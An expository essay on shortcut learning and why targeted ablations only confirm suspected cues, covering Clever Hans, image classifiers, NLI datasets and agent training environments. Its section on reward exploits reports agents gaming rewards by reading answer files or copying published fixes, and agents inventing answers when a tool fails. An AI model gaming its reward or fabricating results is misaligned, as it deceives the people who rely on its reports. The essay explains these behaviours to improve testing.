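# Why targeted ablations confirm only suspected shortcuts: lessons from vision, language and medical imaging for AI agents

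## Shortcuts, cues and the tests that look for them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on a feature irrelevant to the task, called the cue. For example, a program that sorts animal photographs may label one "cow" whenever it contains grass. Grass is the cue, and the rule fails when the cow is on a beach.

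Some cues come from the world, such as the grass that cows often stand on. Others are artifacts, which are regularities people introduce through the way they build a dataset or training environment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a program that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a cue from the world, while a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an artifact of how someone collected them. The survey formally defines a spurious correlation as any correlation between the answer and an input feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so finding an artifact in the data doesn't establish that the model has a shortcut. Relevance also depends on what people want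 the model to do. If they wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the beak would not.

The obvious check for a suspected cue is a targeted ablation, which changes only that cue and measures whether behaviour changes. Targeted ablations can't test cues that nobody has thought of, and ordinary testing is little help with those.

### Why a test from the same source misses a shortcut

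Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set. The test cases are new to the model, but they come from the same source and contain the same regularities. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the consequence with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It fell to random guessing on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned only where the shapes were.

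At least three rules solve the original problem: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. All three give the same answer on every picture from that source. Let $P$ be the source, and let $f$ and $g$ be two rules with $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ that $P$ can produce. Then $f$ and $g$ get the same score on any test set from $P$, however large. Only cases on which the rules disagree can separate them, and $P$ cannot produce such cases.

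Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some rules solve the training data, some of those also solve new data from the same source, and fewer still, including the intended rule, also work on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same source but fails on systematically different data.

Real cues seldom predict the label as perfectly as the corners in the toy problem. A large collection of photographs will include a few cows on beaches, so a same-source test does contain some cases on which the grass rule and the cow rule disagree, but they barely affect the average score. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the data used to choose between models and the data used for the final test often share the training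 data's spurious correlations, which keeps scores high at both stages. Someone who already suspects grass can score the cows without it separately, but nobody else has a reason to sort the pictures that way.

Test data from a new source must also differ in the feature that the shortcut uses. Varying the size of the stars and moons would expose a rule that counts white pixels, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, but not a rule that uses position. An investigator who suspected pixel counting, varied the sizes and saw no drop in performance would have ruled out pixel counting but missed the position rule that the network had learned.

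### The horse that could count

Classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong feature are called "Clever Hans predictors", after a horse in Berlin that in 1904 seemed able to calculate, read, name the day for a date and recognise musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a circus trick seem unlikely. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives a full account of the investigation that solved the case and includes the records of an earlier, unsuccessful one.

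That earlier inquiry took place in September 1904, when thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether anyone was giving the horse signals on purpose. Stumpf wrote that nobody had appointed the group, though popular accounts call it an official commission. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, and saw no signals. They reported that there were no tricks and also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind.

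The commission had a better test available. In five trials, the zoologist Schillings told Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who had not heard the number, came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the result. In its record, the commission excused this by noting that Schillings had twice told the horse to repeat the number. The published report cites trials with a questioner who did not know the answer as part of the evidence that Hans was not responding to signals.

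That autumn Stumpf, his co-worker Oskar Pfungst and a colleague tried the idea again with proper controls. They kept the task the same and varied whether the questioner knew the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody present knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
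| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

These trials showed that Hans depended on a person who knew the answer, though nobody yet knew how the answer reached him. The results would have been the same whether the cue was a whisper, a glance or a shift of posture. The method worked only if nobody nearby knew the answer. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right, and his keeper, who was present, turned out to know those four days. The trials also rested on a broad suspicion that the information came from people. If Hans had been reading a secret mark on the cards, he would have kept answering correctly and appeared able to read.

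Finding the signal was harder, and the first guesses were wrong. Stumpf had expected some sort of nasal whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed. Von Osten also thought the signal was a sound, and his trials seemed to confirm it. When he blocked the path from his mouth to the horse's ear, Hans failed in 95% of 20 trials; when he left a path open, Hans answered all 28 correctly. Although this targeted ablation looked clean, it pointed to the wrong cue. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the sound blocked, and just as many when he did not even think the question to himself. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten expected the horse to fail and moved accordingly, so blocking the sound also changed the real signal.

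Schillings made the opposite mistake. He tried to disturb Hans with movements, saw no effect and concluded that visual signs played no part. But he had only tried movements that the horse did not respond to.

Pfungst used blinders to narrow the search for the signal. With large ones, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Smaller blinders, which he could perhaps peer over, had given more ambiguous results, and several observers had taken these as evidence that he needed no visual help. Once it was clear that the signal was visual, Pfungst watched von Osten until he found it. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped.

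Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. Hans began to tap when Pfungst stooped to write a note. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. 26 trials of this sort gave the same result.

The investigation used different methods to detect, identify and confirm the cue. Trials with questioners who did not know the answer showed that the horse depended on a still unknown cue. Investigators then identified it by watching von Osten, using the trials with blinders as a guide to where to look. Deliberate head movements confirmed it. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless for the others. A targeted ablation can confirm a cue, but only if researchers already have a candidate to test. The commission could draw on a professional's knowledge of animal signals, but that knowledge did not include the right candidate.

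### Agents and their training environments

In current usage, an agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reading the results. Developers train agents in simulated workplaces. In an overview for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe a typical one, with a software repository that contains a bug, tools for reading and editing the code, and a scoring program that runs tests to check whether the bug is fixed. The task, tools and scoring program together make up the training environment.

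*ARISE* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes the procedure compactly. A task $x$ consists of an instruction, an environment and some tools. At step $t$ the model receives the history $h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, which contains the task and all earlier actions and their results. It produces an action $a_t$, either text or a tool call, and the environment returns a result $o_t$. After the last step the scoring program assigns a reward $R(x, \tau)$ to the whole sequence $\tau$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward over many tasks, in practice by comparing several attempts at the same task and making the better-scoring ones more likely.

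A reward for the outcome does not depend on why the agent took each step. If an accidental regularity in the environment reliably predicts the right next action, an agent loses no reward in training by following it. For example, the relevant file's name, the prompt's layout, the tools' names or the order of steps may be the same in every task. Reusing environments makes this worse. According to Barber and Denain, one simulated spreadsheet program may serve hundreds of tasks, and any oddity in it then recurs in all of them.

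Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, altered such regularities one at a time. They trained two versions of a small open model on map queries and calculations, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating recorded solutions. Simple format changes did little harm to either version. Replacing the tool names with random strings hurt the imitation-trained version badly and the reinforcement-trained version less. Both did much worse when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another, even though the documentation stated the new order, because the familiar sequence had become a cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar result for cues that its researchers planted in the prompts.

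The same worry applies to the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its standing instructions, tool definitions and rules for taking turns. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?*, a developer's account of its own model, reports that good benchmark scores collapsed when the scaffold was switched. In the comparison by *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model did worse on at least one scaffold it had not been trained on.

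Varied training may prevent agents from relying on shortcuts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that training on more tool-call templates improved results with the amount of data held constant, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports skills that transferred well to eight set-ups. However, *DCAS* includes a model that was trained on varied formats and still depended on the conventions it had learned. An artifact in a training environment therefore makes a shortcut possible, but does not show that a given agent uses it.

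### Shortcuts and reward exploits

A reward exploit is a way to get reward through a flaw in the scoring or the environment, without doing the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to play Tetris but paused the game forever to avoid losing. Developers told Barber and Denain about models that search for a published solution or open later versions of a repository, where the bug is already fixed.

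Geirhos and colleagues count such behaviour as shortcut learning, and *SENTINEL* (2026), on training agents to use tools, mentions the two together in the phrase "artifacts of the reward or environment". For testing, it is useful to distinguish shortcuts from reward exploits. An agent with a shortcut does the training task correctly and fails only when the cue changes, whereas an agent with a reward exploit has not done the task even in training. A careful reader of the exploiting agent's record may therefore catch it copying the fix, but the record of an agent using a shortcut shows the task done correctly.

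The two overlap when an exploit depends on an artifact. For example, an agent might learn to open a file that holds the expected answers and has the same name in every environment. Reading the answers is a reward exploit, and the file name is a cue. If renaming the file stops the behaviour, the ablation has confirmed that the agent relied on this cue. But an agent that finds the renamed file by searching the folders will pass the ablation and still read the answers.

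Other cases are hard to classify as either an artifact of the task set or a flaw in the reward. When a necessary tool failed permanently and had no substitute, the agents that Lv and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning often remarked on the failure and then made up an answer. The task set may have caused this, because every training task had been solvable, but so may the reward, because the scoring gave nothing for declining. Lv and colleagues lean towards blaming the reward. Agents trained by imitation also made up answers, but for them the evidence favours the task set, because adding examples of unsolvable tasks to the demonstrations raised the rate of correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.2%.

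## What a targeted ablation measures and what it cannot see

To run a targeted ablation, an investigator names a cue and builds counterfactual pairs, each with two versions of the same case that differ only in that cue. The investigator runs the system on both versions, averages the difference in behaviour across pairs, and works out how far chance could have shifted that average.

Let $x_i$ be a case that contains cue $A$, and $x_i^{-A}$ the same case without it. Let $f$ be whatever the investigator measures, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the probability a classifier assigns to a diagnosis. With $n$ pairs, the estimated effect of the cue is

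$$\hat\Delta_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = f(x_i) - f(x_i^{-A}),$$

and the 95% range is roughly $\hat\Delta_A \pm 1.96\, s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences $d_i$. Suppose that in 200 pairs, removing the cue turns 16 correct answers into wrong ones, turns 6 wrong answers into correct ones and changes nothing in the rest. The estimated effect is 10/200, or 5 percentage points, and the range runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points.

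*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this kind on chest X-rays. Many heart patients have a pacemaker, so a program meant to diagnose heart disease can end up detecting the pacemaker instead. The researchers used an image generator to erase pacemakers, and in one X-ray this cut the predicted probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.19. To check the method, they trained three classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, using sets of X-rays in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the diseased patients had a pacemaker. Erasing the pacemaker lowered the average prediction by 0.40 for the first classifier and 0.14 for the second, but barely changed it for the third, which was trained on balanced data.

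Comparing accuracy on patients with and without a pacemaker would be easier, but the two groups may differ in other ways. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry text markers, as Weng and colleagues point out, the comparison can't show which of the two the classifier uses. Both images in a counterfactual pair show the same patient, so a difference in the prediction must come from the edit.

The average can also hide effects that cancel out. If removing a cue helps on half the cases and does equal harm on the other half, $\hat\Delta_A$ is zero. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this, but that average never quite reaches zero. It was 0.12 even for the classifier trained on balanced data.

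### Why a clean result for one cue leaves the others open

The two versions in a pair differ only in the cue under test. For example, a system might add up its evidence as $f(x) = w_0 r + w_A a + w_B b$, where $r$ is the relevant feature and $a$ and $b$ are 1 when cues $A$ and $B$ are present and 0 otherwise. Removing $A$ changes the total by $w_A$. The term for $B$ is the same in both versions and cancels, so the result would be identical whether $w_B$ were zero or enormous. Holding everything else fixed lets the investigator attribute the change to $A$, but it also prevents the test from providing any information about $B$.

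A clean result for $A$ might shift someone's opinion of $B$ a little. It could suggest that the developers were careful, which makes $B$ less likely. But if the investigator is already sure that some shortcut explains a suspiciously good score, ruling out $A$ makes $B$ more likely. Both inferences rest on background beliefs, not on the measurement.

Training data alone can't show which features are shortcuts either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this for data with two features that both predict the label. The data fit equally well whether the first feature is relevant and the second is the shortcut cue, or the reverse. On cases where the two features disagree, any classifier's accuracies under these two accounts add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or lower. Choosing between the accounts requires outside knowledge of which feature matters.

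### How much a set of clean tests should reassure anyone

Suppose an investigator puts the chance that a system relies on a harmful shortcut at $p$. If there is such a shortcut, let $c$ be the chance that its cue is on the list of cues to test, and let $s$ be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the chance that they detect reliance on a listed cue. Assume that the tests never give a false alarm. A system with a harmful shortcut then passes every test with probability $1-cs$, and a system without one always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a clean record still has a harmful shortcut is

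$$\frac{p(1-cs)}{p(1-cs)+(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-cs)}{1-pcs}.$$

Here is what remains of an initial suspicion of 60%:

| Chance that the cue is on the list ($c$) | Remaining chance with $s=0.9$ | Remaining chance with $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 0% |

If the list has only a 10% chance of containing the right cue ($c = 0.1$), a full set of clean results lowers the suspicion from 60% to about 58%. Raising the tests' sensitivity from 0.9 to 1 would lower it by only another 0.3 points. Doubling $c$ to 0.2 instead would lower it to 55%.

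The tests cannot measure $c$. Testing the same cue in 200 wordings may raise $s$, but it doesn't change $c$. A long list of cues doesn't guarantee a high $c$ either, because people list the cues they have met before, as the commission on Clever Hans did. Developers also fix the shortcuts they find, so the ones that survive in a mature system are more likely to depend on cues that nobody listed.

### Redundant cues

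The sensitivity $s$ can also be low, even for a cue that everyone suspects. One reason is that cues can be redundant, with any one of them enough to trigger the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent has to open the right configuration file. In training, that file always came first in the folder and had a name ending in "main". The agent has learned to open a file with either feature.

| Version of the task | Success rate |
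|---|---|
| Both cues present | 95% |
| File renamed | 95% |
| File moved down the list | 95% |
| File renamed and moved | 40% |

Ablating either cue alone has no effect on the success rate, so an investigator who suspected both cues and tested them one at a time would rule out both. Only ablating them together shows that 55 points of the success rate depend on them.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. For 20 suspected cues there are 20 single removals, 190 pairs and 1,048,575 combinations in all. A cheaper plan is to strip out all 20 at once and then put them back one at a time, which takes 21 tests. For the imaginary agent, the stripped version gives 40%, and restoring either the name or the position brings back 95%. However, this only works if the list contains all the redundant cues. If nobody thought of the file's position, the file stays first in every version, success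 stays at 95%, and the name looks harmless. An unlisted cue can thus hide a listed one, so a poor list lowers $s$ as well as $c$. (Putting cues back singly also misses those that work only together, including cues that exist only in the combination of two parts of the input.)

Alavi gives a numerical example in which a finer measurement solves the problem. A classifier adds up evidence and answers correctly whenever the total is above zero. The relevant feature contributes 1 and two shortcut cues contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. If one cue points the wrong way, the total is $1+0.8-0.8=1$ and the answer is still right. If both do, the total is $1-0.8-0.8=-0.6$ and the answer is wrong. An investigator who reverses one cue at a time and counts changed answers finds nothing, but one who measures the total sees it fall by 1.6 each time.

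The same thing happened in an experiment where Alavi added eight artificial cues, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border, to photographs of cats and dogs. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five training runs, but measuring how far each edit moved the classifier's score revealed all eight. This method requires access to the scores and helps only where the cues' effects on the score add together. The imaginary agent above checks whether either mark is present, so a single edit may not change its score.

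### Faulty edits and small samples

The formula for $\hat\Delta_A$ assumes that the edit removes the cue and changes nothing else. Edits can fail in either respect. When Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background to the other type. A test that uses such edits underestimates the effect, because both versions in many pairs still contain the cue. Other edits change too much, as von Osten's sound-blocking trials probably did. Weng and colleagues show faces in which the generator was supposed to remove a smile but also altered other features.

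A system may also fail on an edited case only because the edit makes it look strange. The usual protection is a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the cue's meaning unchanged, such as swapping one forest for another. Alavi first compared the effect of suspected cues with that of trivial pixel changes, and 10 of 30 placebos counted as shortcuts by that standard. When Alavi used the placebos as the standard instead, none of them counted as shortcuts, but all the cues found in the first round still did.

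Small samples cause both missed shortcuts and false alarms. If a cue decides the answer in 5% of cases, 20 pairs have a 36% chance of containing none of those cases. Even if 50 pairs show no change, the true rate of change could be as high as 6%. In the earlier example, the investigator would need about 340 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect. Agents add more noise because the same agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, so each version needs several runs. Running 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold reduces that chance but makes real effects easier to miss.

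### Fixing one shortcut can make another worse

When an ablation shows that a system relies on a cue, developers normally retrain the system to stop using it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) investigated how this affects the system's other shortcuts. Most earlier work had used data with a single known shortcut, so they built a dataset with two.

Each picture in the UrbanCars dataset has a car in the middle, a scene behind it and an object to its right. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, with alleys behind urban cars and forest roads behind country cars. The object also matches 95% of the time, with a fire hydrant or stop sign beside urban cars and a cow or horse beside country cars. The two cues are independent given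 the type of car, so both match in 90.25% of pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test pictures contain all combinations equally often.

The researchers first computed accuracy on a mixture like the training data and then measured how far it changed when one or both cues pointed the wrong way. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
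|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix, which pastes patches of one picture into another | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Balancing the data by background only | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balancing the data by object only | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The first row shows partly redundant cues in a trained network. The separate losses add up to 26.5 points, but the joint loss is 69.2, because each cue makes up for much of the damage when only the other is wrong.

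In the rows on balancing, the method removed the shortcut it targeted, but the loss from the other cue grew three- or fourfold. An ablation of the targeted cue would not have revealed this increase. All four methods tested with labels for only one of the two cues showed the same pattern, whichever cue was labelled. Supplying labels for both cues avoided it, but one such method, balancing by background and object together, cut accuracy on the usual mixture to 71.1%, presumably because so few training pictures have both cues wrong.

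Some methods don't need labels because they infer the shortcut from the errors of a partly trained model. They failed because they find whichever shortcut is most prominent at that stage of training. After one pass through the data, the standard model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were just above 70%. When one method relied on the first pass, it reduced the accuracy loss from a wrong background to 4.2 points but raised the loss from a wrong object to 24.7. When it relied on the second pass, the losses were 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

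The second part of the study concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Many of the training pictures in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory or a contact there. Li and colleagues say little about how they noticed it, but they report two signs. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified only 48% of cartons correctly, compared with 76% of images across all classes, because none of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network also highlighted the watermark.

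ImageNet-W adds a transparent watermark to every picture in the ImageNet validation set to measure how much models rely on watermarks. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", though the models reacted to such writing whatever it said. Adding it cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models tested. Accuracy on pictures of real cartons, however, rose by 26.7 points on average. It also rose by 12 to 16 points for CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Carton pictures in a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP have watermarks too.

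Experiments on ImageNet also showed trade-offs between shortcuts, but this evidence is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the model's dependence on texture but raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points. With only 50 validation pictures per class, that increase amounts to three pictures. The evidence for amplification therefore comes mainly from UrbanCars, whose pictures are artificial, and from later experiments such as Alavi's, which used birds pasted onto real scenes. In Alavi's experiments, training the model to ignore the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

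Alavi also explains how this can happen. Suppose the relevant feature contributes 2 to the total, the background 2.5 and the object 1. When only the background is wrong, the total is $2-2.5+1=0.5$, and the answer is right only because of the object. If retraining removes the object's influence, the total becomes $-0.5$ and the answer is wrong, even though the model relies on the background no more than before. When both cues are wrong, retraining still improves the total in this example, from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$. The UrbanCars results mostly agree. Every method that used labels for a single cue had a smaller loss with both cues wrong than standard training did, while CutMix, which targets neither cue, had a larger one. So repairing a known shortcut is usually worthwhile, but every ablation on the list needs to be rerun afterwards, including those that showed no effect.

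The Last Layer Ensemble did best on pictures where both cues were wrong. It trains a separate output layer for each kind of edit and learns which layer to use for a given picture. But someone has to specify which kinds of shortcut to expect, so the method isn't trained to handle any kind they leave out.

An investigator who has identified the right cue may still not know which classes it affects. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of Chinese characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each class's output in 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. Besides cartons, they found strong responses in classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, an older network, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive. Digits and Latin letters mostly affected classes that naturally involve text, such as "web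 site" and "book jacket". An investigator who knew about the watermark but checked only cartons would have missed most of these effects.

### Changing the answer and leaving the cues alone

A targeted ablation changes a cue and keeps the correct answer the same. Researchers can also do the reverse and edit a case just enough to change the correct answer, leaving everything irrelevant in place, so that they don't have to name the irrelevant features.

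In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used this idea to create training data. They paid online workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, with no unnecessary changes. Workers made similar edits to sentence pairs from natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Rewriting a review took about five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

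Word-counting classifiers trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of new original reviews right, but only 51% of rewritten ones. They had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. The workers who rewrote the reviews had left these words unchanged, so in the combined data each appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews, and classifiers trained on that data stopped using them. A word-counting classifier trained on both versions scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the rewrites. BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text, showed a smaller drop when trained only on originals, from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on rewrites. Training it on both versions raised these figures to 88.5% and 95.1%.

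So the method removed cues that nobody had listed, which no targeted ablation can do. But it can also teach the model to ignore relevant features that the workers didn't think to edit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a sentence saying that two children "are eating something". A worker makes the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now occurs in both the true and the false version, just as "horror" occurs in both kinds of review, and the model learns to ignore it. It will then miss the error when someone changes "two" to "three". In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, adding the edited data makes the model worse than leaving it out.

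They found the same effect in real data. They sorted the workers' edits by type, such as inserting words, swapping single words or adding a negation, and trained a model called RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on insertions, it got 79.3% of new insertions right but only 55.0% of negations, compared with 69.3% of negations after training on the same amount of ordinary data. With the amount of data held constant, accuracy on sentences from another source rose as they included more types of edit. Collecting more examples from the same workers did not help in the same way, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better. The advantage of edited data also disappeared with a stronger pre-trained model. On the other source, edited data raised BERT's score slightly, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

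Editing can also create new artifacts. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On test sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. BERT could also tell rewritten film reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts build a contrast set by making small changes to one test case, most of which change the correct answer. They don't look at any model's output while they write. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every case right, including the original. If it relies on a cue that the edits leave unchanged, it repeats its old answer and fails.

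Accuracy fell on the contrast sets for all ten datasets, and consistency was often much lower still. On DROP, whose questions require arithmetic about a passage of text, a strong model's score dropped from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39.0%. On film reviews, consistency was 77.8%. People did almost as well on the edited cases in three of the four datasets where the researchers checked, and 6.8 points worse in the fourth, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' lower scores.

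The most striking result came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored above 95% on a standard benchmark but was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets, because it mostly used the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. Finding this shortcut didn't require anyone to suspect it in advance, only to think that a good parser should tell the two sentences apart.

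Contrast sets also handle redundant cues better, because they change the right answer and leave all the cues in place, so every cue points to the wrong answer. An ablation that removes only one cue leaves the others to support the right answer. However, failing a contrast set doesn't identify the cue, and experts still choose which relevant features to vary. Gardner and colleagues accept that their sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure shows a problem but a pass doesn't rule one out. The sets take moderate effort to build. A typical edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 cases took 17 to 50 hours, though each edit for the grammar program took about 15 minutes.

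### What targeted ablations do well

Targeted ablation tests a specific suspicion more directly than any other method discussed so far. A difference between patient groups or a failure on a contrast set can have several explanations, whereas a well-made counterfactual pair leaves only one. It also measures the size of the effect, so developers can decide what to repair first. They may not need to repair everything. In Alavi's linear model, every combination of misleading cues becomes harmless once the relevant feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, and removing the strongest shortcuts first is the quickest way to reach that point.

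Many ablations also take little work. A short program can add a watermark to 50,000 pictures in exactly the same way for every model being compared. This suits regression testing, in which developers rerun a fixed set of tests on each new version to check that old faults have not returned. The objection about unlisted cues does not apply there, because the cue is known. ImageNet-W is such a test for the watermark, and every shortcut discovered by other means can become a permanent test of the same kind.

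The list may be nearly complete in a narrow setting. Someone who wrote the program that generates a set of training tasks can check which features it keeps constant, so $c$ could be close to 1. There is no comparable list of features for photographs and text from the web.

For the cues on the list, clean results can support a numerical guarantee. Alavi derives an upper limit on a model's error rate on any mixture of original and edited cases. The limit is roughly the ordinary error rate plus the largest share of answers that any one edit changes, with allowances for sample size and for faulty edits that the automatic check misses. On the bird pictures, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, and the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The guarantee assumes that the check does not favour edits that leave the model's answer unchanged, and it covers only listed edits applied one at a time.

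## Language data: hiding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of each input, to test whether that part is enough to predict the answer. It requires only a guess about where a cue might be, whereas a targeted ablation requires researchers to specify the cue. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

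Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. These labels depend on the premise, so a model that gets only the second sentence, the hypothesis, should do no better than chance.

These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 pairs. Online workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The labels are therefore about equally common, and a program that always gives the most common one gets 34% right, which is the majority-class baseline.

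Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test case down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training cases.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test cases.

Accuracy well above the majority-class baseline shows that the remaining part of the input carries information about the label. This result describes the data, not other models, because the model in step 3 is built only for this test.

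### Words that gave the label away

Several teams independently published hypothesis-only results in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. It classified 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly from the hypotheses alone, almost twice the majority-class baseline. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises include fiction, letters and telephone conversations, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%.

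Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets and beat the baseline on six:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
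| SPR | Templates filled from older data | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science exam answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Programs swapped in possible paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |

To find out what the network might be using, Poliak and colleagues calculated how strongly each word $w$ predicts each label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

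In the SNLI sentences they examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, and 88% of those were contradictions.

The workers' habits explain most of these words. SNLI's captions describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict any activity is to write that the person is asleep. Many of the photos show dogs, which probably explains why "cat" also marks contradictions. To write an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", or dropped a number. To write a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad", so neutral sentences tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues note that the instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The example entailment in the instructions contains both "animals" and "outdoors",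 which became two of the strongest signs of entailment, and the neutral example adds a purpose.

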